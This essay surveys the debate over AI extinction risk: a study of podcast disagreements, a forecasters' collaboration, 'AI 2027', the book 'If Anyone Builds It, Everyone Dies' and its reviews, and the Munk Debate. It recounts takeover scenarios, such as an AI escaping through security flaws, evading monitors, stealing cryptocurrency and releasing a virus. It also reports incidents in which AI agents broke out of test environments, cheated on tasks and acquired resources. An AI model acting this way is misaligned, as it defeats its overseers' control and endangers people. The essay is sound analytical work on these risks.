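| Factual | Something is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | A term means this, or includes that | 5.5% | 4.0% |

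Guests state many facts, and their opponents mostly don't dispute them. Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about what will happen or what causes what. The thousands of pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions, so they contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues therefore resampled the conclusions instead of the pairs, and causal disagreements were still 6 to 17 percentage points more common than expected from the mix of premises.

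### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The study's main example is the contrast between LeCun, in episode 416, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, in episode 431. LeCun, who had also argued his case in a 2023 debate, gave Fridman three arguments for his view that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and that engineers can manage them.

The first is about control. LeCun thinks superintelligence will emerge gradually, through systems that are each a little smarter than the last. He expects engineers to build something as smart as a cat, add guardrails, and work upwards. He regards the desire to dominate as a trait of social species, and thinks people have no significant incentive to put it into machines and good reason to leave it out. He concedes that large language models are not controllable in the way he wants, and proposes instead systems that would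 pursue explicit objectives, including rules such as "obey humans". He compares this work to the development of the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining designs over decades without first discovering a general theory of safety. If some systems went rogue anyway, he thinks people could use the well-behaved ones against them.

LeCun's second argument is that a language model gives someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon little that search engines and libraries don't, and cannot provide the practical expertise the work requires. He added that even states avoid biological weapons, because they are banned and because a state would struggle to protect its own population. LeCun was speaking in early 2024, about the language models of that time.

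LeCun's third argument is that people will develop defences against harmful AI, as they have developed countermeasures to technological breakthroughs throughout history. He argues that an AI that tries to manipulate somebody will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He also doesn't expect anyone to keep a decisive lead, because advances in AI spread quickly through the industry.

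Yampolskiy makes a single argument, that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, then keep it free of bugs for a century or more. His argument also assumes that no complex software has ever met that standard, a premise he left unstated and the models added. Mathematical proofs about a program can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the program rewrites itself. It could also store parts of its code where no proof would cover them, all while it kept learning and dealing with malicious people. People can recover from ordinary computer security failures, but not from an existential catastrophe.

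The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy and classed three as roots. The first is a forecast about whether AI will become more capable slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is causal and concerns whether good AIs could contain rogue ones, so that people recover from a failure. The third, which the models labelled factual, is whether the long history of countermeasures that LeCun cites applies to a danger that allows only one mistake. Yampolskiy denies that it does. The other four, including the clash between the turbojet and perpetual motion machine analogies, supposedly follow from the forecast. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

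The analysis is useful, but some of its labels are doubtful. Whether past countermeasures are a guide to superintelligence is closer to a forecast than to a checkable fact. The analysis also seems to make too much depend on its forecast of how fast AI will improve. Even if Yampolskiy accepted that AI will improve slowly, he could still say that no proof reaches certainty and that a century without bugs is impossible, so at least one of the "derivative" disagreements would remain.

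LeCun says the risk is manageable and Yampolskiy says safety can't be guaranteed. Both can be true, as they are of passenger aircraft. They conflict only because Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final, in which case managing the risk would require something close to a guarantee. Their most important disagreement is therefore about whether people could survive the first serious failure and learn from it. If so, LeCun's turbojet is a good model. Otherwise the comparison fails, because turbojets were refined over decades by engineers who could continue their work after crashes.

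### Andreessen against Yudkowsky

In episode 386, Andreessen called the argument that AI could cause human extinction unfounded speculation because it makes no testable predictions. He also thought it was contradictory, because the AI would have to be able to destroy the world yet be so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could misdirect it.

In episode 368, Yudkowsky had given Fridman a specific scenario. Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet, so a system that understands its situation and can find security flaws could escape through one. It would prefer this to asking a human for help, which is slow and might raise the alarm. It would leave a decoy behind, move to a less closely watched computing cluster, and improve itself there until it could kill everyone.

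Andreessen's charge of contradiction does not apply to the version of the argument that most advocates now give, in which the AI understands what people want but pursues something else. His complaint about testing is stronger, but it applies to some steps in Yudkowsky's story more than others. The break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows that models can escape a test environment and exploit security flaws. It is not evidence for the later steps that sceptics find hardest to believe, in which a system improves itself unobserved and then destroys humanity.

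Koçak and colleagues write that this dispute is partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence. They acknowledge that their five types do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. The percentages therefore understate how often guests disagree about method.

### Limits of the podcast study

Fridman picks the guests and asks the questions, and he favours science and technology, which may be one reason values make up so small a share of the disagreement. The labels also hide some differences over values. Four guests argued that machines could carry life from Earth to other planets even if biological humans died out. The models labelled this as optimism, although somebody who wants humans to survive would not see it that way.

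Language models also did nearly all of the coding. Two doctoral students checked the reasoning that the models had extracted from thirty summaries, and accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. However, models had also written those summaries, and the students did not check the later steps, which produced the percentages. The main check on those steps is how often the models agreed. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict 74% of the time and located it in exactly the same premises 60% of the time. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a human check would be.

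The paired speakers were also mostly answering Fridman, not each other. If they had debated directly, LeCun might have conceded that some failures cannot be undone, or Yampolskiy that a risk can be tolerable without a guarantee of safety. Some podcasts have since hosted direct debates, but it is hard to change one's mind in a couple of hours in front of an audience.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

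In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Participants had far more time than podcast guests, and no audience. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 22 participants in two groups of eleven. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts on AI or related subjects. The concerned group were all experts, whom the project had found through effective altruists and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

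The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which FRI defined more narrowly than most people who quote a p(doom). For an outcome to count, humanity had to go extinct or collapse, for at least a million years, to fewer than a million people or a tiny economy. A world in which AI had taken control but left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

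| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Rosenberg and colleagues note that, of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

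Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so the participants had not simply failed to listen. But a commenter on the EA Forum pointed out at least one gap. The concerned group began its account of its own position with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and the sceptics' summary left this out. The omission was serious because this claim leads many advocates to reject multiplying together the probabilities of the steps in their argument.

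The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate, and preferred those that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations would move them. The concerned group would be reassured by a negative finding, because AI would have progressed for several more years without the danger appearing. Yet the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

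Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned participants would change their views mainly in response to news about alignment research, and the sceptics in response to news about lethal technologies or AI systems that seek power. Neither group would learn much from AI's near-term economic effects, or from progress in many of the abilities that make headlines. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, though breaking in to steal test answers doesn't show that a model can copy itself or resist shutdown.

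The groups were closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% to a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450.

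Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust arguments with many steps. In the comments on the EA Forum, one reader suggested that concerned people need long arguments because they predict a break with all precedent. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The second reader also thought it a bad sign that the case for concern had not persuaded people selected for their forecasting record.

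Despite that record, superforecasters have shown no advantage on AI so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored an earlier, larger project's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. The underestimates are a reason to doubt the sceptics' sense of how slowly things change, but they are weak evidence about extinction, since a person can misjudge the speed of AI and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

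Disagreements outside AI can also leave beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

The gap may matter less for policy than its size suggests. Several people in the sceptical group found even their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

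### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two long texts published in April 2025 took up the dispute about speed by describing the future in detail. One of them, "AI 2027", is a scenario by Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues including Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. In it, progress accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research, and superintelligence soon follows. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI kills humanity. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not claim that events would keep to this timetable, but they expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade.

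In "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their forecast that the large economic and social effects will arrive "on the timescale of decades". They think progress depends on things outside the laboratory, such as data from real use, the slow work of making systems reliable, and the willingness of organisations to adopt them. A better-designed AI can't remove these obstacles by itself, so they don't expect automated AI research to produce superintelligence.

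The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep it safe by controlling it without solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, about why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

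In July 2025 some authors from both sides met at a workshop and spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. Many of these depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. Both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side only barely agreed. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

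They also expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years, but none of them would be much surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor take this gap as a sign that the tests measure the wrong thing, and expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. According to "AI 2027", the gap is smaller, and some of the tests are good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

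The agreement on policy is more surprising. Both sides hold that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that today's systems should not have autonomous control of anything critical. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also agree that a secret, rapid jump in AI capabilities inside a company would be dangerous. These are substantial concessions from two well-known sceptics, but the "AI 2027" side doesn't think such measures are enough. It expects other methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would leave alignment as the only protection.

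Kapoor and colleagues hope to develop measurements that would show in advance which future is coming. This will be difficult because the two views predict much the same thing for the next few years. A reader of the joint article asked the "AI 2027" team to suppose that AI did 60% to 70% of the work of AI research while humans supplied the new ideas. The article already contains a partial answer, which is that automating one part of research moves the bottleneck to another, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. Both sides would therefore expect such a world to look fairly normal. Their predictions differ clearly only once AI can do nearly all of the research, and if "AI 2027" is right, there would then be little time left to act on the result.

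## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, five months after "AI 2027". Unlike that scenario, the book does not try to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the date is hard to predict but the result is easy to predict, just as anyone can tell that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though nobody can say where each molecule will end up. If anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", they write, everyone on Earth will die.

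Three years before the book came out, Yudkowsky had sounded close to giving up. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the public to help prevent human extinction. They call the situation lethal by default but not hopeless, because superintelligence does not exist yet.

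### From training to extinction

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* first argues that intelligence gives its owner more power than any other trait. In one of its parables, gods compete for dominion through the species they sponsor, and the god of the apes announces that it is about to win. The other gods object that apes have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god cannot see how an ape's body would ever produce rocket fuel. Apes with good enough brains still reached the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares also see no reason for intelligence to stop at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's separate statement of its case, gives the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

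Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the training procedure but not the system it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things, because persistence helps with almost any task. They describe a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer and retrieve a secret. The target computer had failed to start, so the task was impossible as the testers had set it. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control program, and used it to start a new copy of the target that returned the secret.

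The argument depends most on the next claim, that AIs do not end up with the wants their developers train for. The book compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people came to want sex, sweet food, status and much else. An observer of early humans might have concluded that they wanted as many descendants as possible. The difference became obvious only when people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, options their ancestors never had.

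Yudkowsky and Soares apply the comparison to Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, goes through their versions of what Mink might do. In the simplest, which they call a toy example, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat delightedly all day. With one complication, it prefers artificial conversation partners, so it kills the human ones. With another, strings of nonsense trigger its sense of a good chat more strongly than any chat does, much as opioids trigger human pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such complications at once. Until it was powerful enough to act, Mink would tell its makers that it wanted good conversations with people, because that answer kept them happy.

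The book's comparison with evolution gives fairly good support to the claim that an AI system's aims will differ from what its makers intended. It gives weaker support to the further claim that the difference will be large enough to kill everyone, since most people still love their children, even if they have fewer than they could.

The book then tells one story of how humanity might lose. A company called DeepAI builds a system named Sable, which gets much smarter when it runs on more chips. DeepAI runs it on all the company's chips at once to work on hard mathematics problems. Sable finds a way of thinking that its monitors don't recognise, and makes sure its new aims carry over into the weaker version that DeepAI sells. Copies of that version escape, steal cryptocurrency to rent computers, and recruit people who think Sable is their boyfriend. Sable releases a virus that feels like a light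 cold and causes cancer a month later. Governments give it vast computing power to find cures, and hand much of the economy to AI to replace lost workers. Once Sable no longer needs people, it kills them or lets them die as a side effect of its factories.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the Sable story as an example and say nobody can know how an AI takeover would really happen. They are more confident that humanity would have only one attempt at preventing it. Engineers can study an AI that is too weak to take over and correct its faults, but their methods must also work on the first AI that is strong enough, and nobody can test that case safely. The book compares the task to launching a space probe, which no mechanic can reach after take-off, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one flaw the designers missed.

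The book's argument depends on two claims together, that a system would have the wrong aims and that developers would get only one attempt. Building a system with the wrong aims would be a damaging but recoverable mistake if developers could try again, and one attempt might be enough if training produced roughly the right aims. Most of the serious criticism therefore concerns how wrong the aims would be and how much developers could learn from weaker systems beforehand.

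### A treaty against superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty that bans further progress in AI. Anyone who assembled a large cluster of AI chips would have to admit inspectors, and a person without a licence could own only a handful of chips. States would also ban research into more efficient algorithms. If a rogue state kept building, the others would bomb its data centres, even if it threatened nuclear war in return. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the treaty to last for decades, and tentatively suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people could work on alignment.

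MIRI's governance team wrote an example treaty for the book's website because members of the US House and Senate had asked for concrete legislation, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI warned readers that its staff were not policymakers and did not know international law well. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a later version with fifteen articles. The first article follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Signatories may not build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. They need not enforce the ban on countries outside the treaty, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it.

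The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Inspectors would monitor any training run above 10²² operations. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴, and would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the ban on new runs would begin at about a twentieth of that amount. The pause letter of 2023 would have let laboratories keep training systems up to GPT-4's level.

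Even sympathetic reviewers disliked the emphasis on airstrikes. Transformer's *Book Review* suggested pointing out that military force implicitly backs every international agreement, instead of talking about bombing data centres. Alexander agreed that the proposal was the standard method of arms control and suited the authors' assumptions, but he would have put it in one dull sentence to give hostile critics less to attack. He also thought the authors had focused on the wrong problem. He had never doubted that major powers could enforce a ban they had agreed on, and wanted to know how to get them to agree.

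The book's last chapter suggests that officials say publicly that their country would stop if enough others did. They give up little by saying so, and it makes it easier for the next country to say the same. For everyone else, the book suggests talking to people they know, doing good journalism, protesting and voting.

### The campaign for the book

MIRI asked supporters to order the book early because advance orders count towards first-week sales, which helps a book reach the bestseller lists. Most of what is known about the results comes from MIRI. In an appeal for donations that December, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list, and that the authors' interviews, with Ezra Klein and Sam Harris among others, had drawn millions of views. The book's supporters ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and included a retired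 three-star general, former directors at the White House National Security Council and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. This range shows that the subject was not yet partisan, but it is weaker evidence of how many supporters accepted the book's thesis. Bernanke, for one, recommended the book as an account of the risks AI could pose.

The tour continued into 2026, with a talk on the book at Harvard and one by Soares at the University of Texas at Austin in February. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the university, announced the Austin talk on his blog. The authors say that Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy of the book in Congress in January.

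MIRI also wrote that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year before. It didn't name the members, and it was asking readers for money at the time. It acknowledged that it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence and that nobody knew how much of the interest would lead to action. It also said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book earned. MIRI's fundraising target was $6 million. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured a matching grant of $1.6 million. Even if the grant is additional to the $1.8 million, the total is well short of the target.

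In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 150 million views within days. A Los Angeles Times column on the resignation, *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), said that Yudkowsky had tried for years "with little luck" to make the public see the urgency. That is a harsh judgement of a bestselling author, and the book may have prepared some of Coxon's readers. Still, a 27-year-old employee got more attention with one post than two well-known writers had with a year of publicity, which suggests that the public cares a great deal about who gives the warning.

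### Reviews in newspapers and magazines

MIRI called journalists' reactions polarised. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book clear, even if its conclusions were hard to accept. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. In New Scientist, Jacob Aron called its arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. The science writer Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Becker accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere, but he thought they had made no scientific case and were helping to promote AI companies' talk of superintelligence by taking it seriously.

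The treaty is the best answer to Becker's last point, because no company would pay for publicity that ends in a ban on its main product. The writer of *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, posted on LessWrong, trusted the book's authors more because their proposal threatened technology companies' profits. The book moved this reviewer towards worrying about extinction but "definitely did not convince" them.

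The complaint about missing science is harder to answer. The book defines intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards chosen results, so a machine can exceed people at both without anyone having to measure its IQ. But this definition does not show that such a machine is coming, or what goals it would have. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* set aside the usual concerns of a book review on the grounds that, given what the book claims, the only question that matters is whether it is right. Few newspaper reviews had the space to try to answer that question.

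Alexander suggested that people quickly dismiss the argument because it is not obviously true and, if it were true, everything would have to change, which would be inconvenient. They conclude that it must be false, then look for a respectable reason, such as a rule that nobody may predict a disaster without a mathematical model. He admitted to treating claims about falling sperm counts the same way. He also thought the habit had some merit because it has spared the world drastic responses to many disasters that never came, though it also left the United States unprepared for COVID. In his opinion, the book needed to show why AI deserves an exception more than it needed to repeat why alignment is difficult.

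### Worried readers who reject the certainty

The most detailed criticism came from people who also fear AI. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, worked on "AI 2027" and puts his own p(doom) below 25%. He estimated MIRI's at around 95% to 99%, while noting that its staff are cagey about the number. He thinks most people in AI safety are uncertain and looking for the least bad next step, such as making companies more transparent. He wrote that MIRI thinks this is like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

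Alexander would recommend the book to ordinary readers as an introduction, but he disliked the Sable story. In the story, a chip-scaling technique turns a safe system into a dangerous one almost overnight, and as far as he knows, nothing quite like that technique exists. Moderates such as Alexander expect many competing AIs to improve over years, with time to catch some of them misbehaving. He wrote that if the authors think a sudden jump is likely, this is their real disagreement with everyone else, and they should have argued for it. He had discussed it with them before and still did not understand their reasons. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the reading list for a video by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, has a section comparing the charity's version of Sable with the book's, and links to several of the book's critics.

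Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, made a similar complaint. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, she wrote that roughly the first two-thirds of the book repeat a story Yudkowsky and others had told online between 2005 and 2008. In that story, an AI improves itself very quickly from modest ability to superintelligence, a process the community calls FOOM, and its values warp beyond recognition along the way. Collier wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to address the many developments in AI since then. She found the book easier to read than Yudkowsky's earlier work but "significantly less coherent" (quoted from the LessWrong copy of her review, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have written a new book*). In the EA Forum thread *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI's staff cited the book as a sign that they could succeed at something new, and a critic responded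 by quoting Collier's review.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument does not need FOOM. The story of Sable partly supports him, because Sable holds back from full superintelligence until late in the plot, worried that it could not align its successor. By then it has already made itself indispensable. But the story still relies on the sudden jump that Alexander objected to, so it is a poor illustration of how a gradual rise would end.

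Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, published a short review criticizing the book's central argument. He thought its comparison of AI training to evolution was weak because developers, unlike natural selection, can test a system in situations they design, look inside it, and retrain it when they dislike what they find. He also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating any misalignment as catastrophic, when an AI with slightly wrong aims might prefer a safe bargain with people to a risky attempt to seize power. He thought they had also assumed, without saying so, a sudden jump in ability. Without such a jump, developers could learn from each generation of AI how to manage the next.

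Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, answered MacAskill on LessWrong. He argued that however smoothly progress goes, there will be a first time that AI systems are able to overpower humanity, and methods that worked on systems without that ability will then be tested for the first time on systems that have it. Bensinger is right that a single decisive test does not require a sudden jump, but gradual progress would make the last system before the test much more like the first one after it. The two sides still disagree about whether good behaviour in a system that could not overpower humanity is evidence about one that could. MacAskill thinks it is, at least in part. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that understood its position would behave well until it no longer had to.

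Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, agrees with the book that an AI's motives may be strange, but thinks it asks for more than safety requires. He argues that developers need a system that declines to go rogue with the options it actually has, even if they wouldn't trust its values with unlimited power over the universe. A strange mind might meet that standard reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence has very many options, and that its makers cannot list them in advance.

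These readers disagreed about the treaty as much as about the forecast. MacAskill thought it was very unlikely and might do harm, because halting the leaders would let slower companies and countries catch up, leaving more of them in the race if development resumed. The treaty would bind the slower ones too, so they would gain only if it left some countries out or collapsed, both of which are realistic possibilities. Transformer's reviewer shared the authors' alarm and thought the world needed a clear call to action, but concluded that the book was too flawed to be one.

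Soares has since made a milder claim than the book's title. His September 2026 essay, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, called the death of everyone "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like present techniques. It added that a weaker view, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, had become mainstream among AI researchers. Someone who holds the weaker view can still want a treaty. Alexander's group agrees about the size of the risk but thinks delay has its own risks. It expects to understand the danger better and have more public support as such systems get closer. MIRI doesn't expect a warning clear enough to justify waiting.

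### The demand for evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the book's fear of catastrophe as well as its certainty. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin their essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They looked for a standard version of that argument to answer and decided that this book came closest, but found parables and analogies instead of the evidence they expected. Today's language models understand instructions well and mostly behave decently, which looks like progress on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such behaviour is little evidence of how a superintelligence would act. Barnett and colleagues ask what observation, short of everyone's death, could then test the theory.

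Advocates answer that some arguments about the future have to rest on reasoning, since waiting for direct evidence of extinction would defeat the purpose. That is fair, and the ice cube example shows that one can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. However, people are sure that ice melts because they have seen it happen many times, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. The theory is also more testable than its critics allow. It predicts that systems will pursue goals in ways their makers did not intend, hide this when they can, and resist correction more skilfully as they improve. If increasingly capable systems did none of these things, and researchers could read their aims directly by examining their internals, the book's case would be much weaker. The book would have been more convincing if it had explained how much such findings would weaken its case.

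Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in the dispute because the treaty would close much of their industry. The book's authors belong to an institute that depends on donors who fear extinction. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are reasons to prefer evidence that appeared after both sides had written down their views.

### The authors' assessment after a year

On the anniversary of the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien gave away 1,000 electronic copies and reviewed the year's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). They begin with AI agents that could automate hours of a programmer's work. By March, they write, Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at a level they compare to a nation state's. They report that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were attacking other companies by July. They accuse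 OpenAI of being only partly honest when it disclosed this at the end of July, and say the August investigations revealed something much worse. Drawing on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and investigate their own mortality.

Several of these events resemble the middle of the Sable story, in which copies of an AI escape, find one another and break into other people's computers. Alexander had complained that each such twist gave readers another chance to find the plot crazy. A reader in September 2026 would find those twists much easier to believe, which counts in the book's favour. The events also support the book's claim that training produces systems that work around obstacles in ways nobody asked for, as o1 had done on a small scale.

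These incidents are weaker evidence for the book's most important claim. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored. An agent that breaks into a company to learn about its score wants something close to what training rewarded, and far from the nonsense that Mink, the book's fictional AI, enjoys in the stranger versions of its story. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that OpenAI wanted honest work and got an interest in the score, which is the kind of gap they had described. Their critics can still point out that people discovered the agents, contained them and studied what had gone wrong, as engineers do after other failures they survive.

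Soares has not become more hopeful over the year. He told Fortune in October that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade, and Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he sees a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left. Unlike the book's claim, this forecast also assumes that someone will build superintelligence within ten years. A reader could accept the book's whole argument and still reject the forecast, because the technology may take longer or governments may stop it.

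## Two live events that polled their audiences

In March 2026 Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard, and many in the audience answered the same questions about AI risk before and after his talk. A Toronto debate between advocates and two sceptics had polled its audience in a similar way nearly three years earlier. The Harvard audience became more worried and the Toronto audience apparently became slightly less so, but the Toronto result is much less reliable.

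### The Munk Debate

At the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, the audience votes on a motion before and after the debate, and the side that gains votes wins. On 22 June 2023 the motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Roy Thomson Hall was sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Bengio argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter three months earlier. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute.

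Tegmark's main argument was that technology's growing power makes mistakes more dangerous. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, he began with technology's growing "blast radius", from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. He thought that trial and error, which makes weaker technologies safe, would fail with superhuman AI. He described three routes to disaster: an AI with the wrong goals, an obedient AI whose owner wants to kill people, and competition. He had explained the third to the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, in an interview for The Hub (2023) recorded just before the debate. He said companies with AI chief executives would beat those without, and armies and governments would face the same pressure, until people were neither in control nor needed.

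The sceptics replied that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their ability to think or their independence. The advocates answered that workers moved from physical to mental work when machines became stronger than people, but may have no other kind of work to move to if machines also surpass them at mental work.

In MLST's podcast commentary *Munk Debate on AI*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. The competition argument does describe a mechanism, but it explains how people could lose control better than how they would die.

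Bengio was most concerned about access. He told The Hub that once AI smarter than people was easy to obtain, it was "almost certain" that somebody, through malice or misunderstanding, would give it instructions that could lead to catastrophe. He also feared that an AI would try to preserve itself, as instrumental convergence predicts. LeCun answered that well-meaning people are more numerous and better funded, so they would have the more powerful AI. He pointed out that social networks already use AI to remove hate speech and terrorist propaganda. His reply is convincing for propaganda, where missing one post does limited harm, but less so for an engineered disease, where the defenders might have to stop every attempt.

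LeCun argued, as he later did to Fridman, that engineers can make AI safe step by step, as they did turbojets. Before the debate he said that if safe human-level AI proved impossible, people would not build it, just as they had abandoned nuclear-powered cars. He thought he had a design that would work, but admitted that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works".

*Munk Debate on AI*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, quotes Bengio as replying that LeCun's proposed solutions implied "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". The post's writer still had some sympathy for LeCun and thought that safety through gradual testing might be the most realistic approach.

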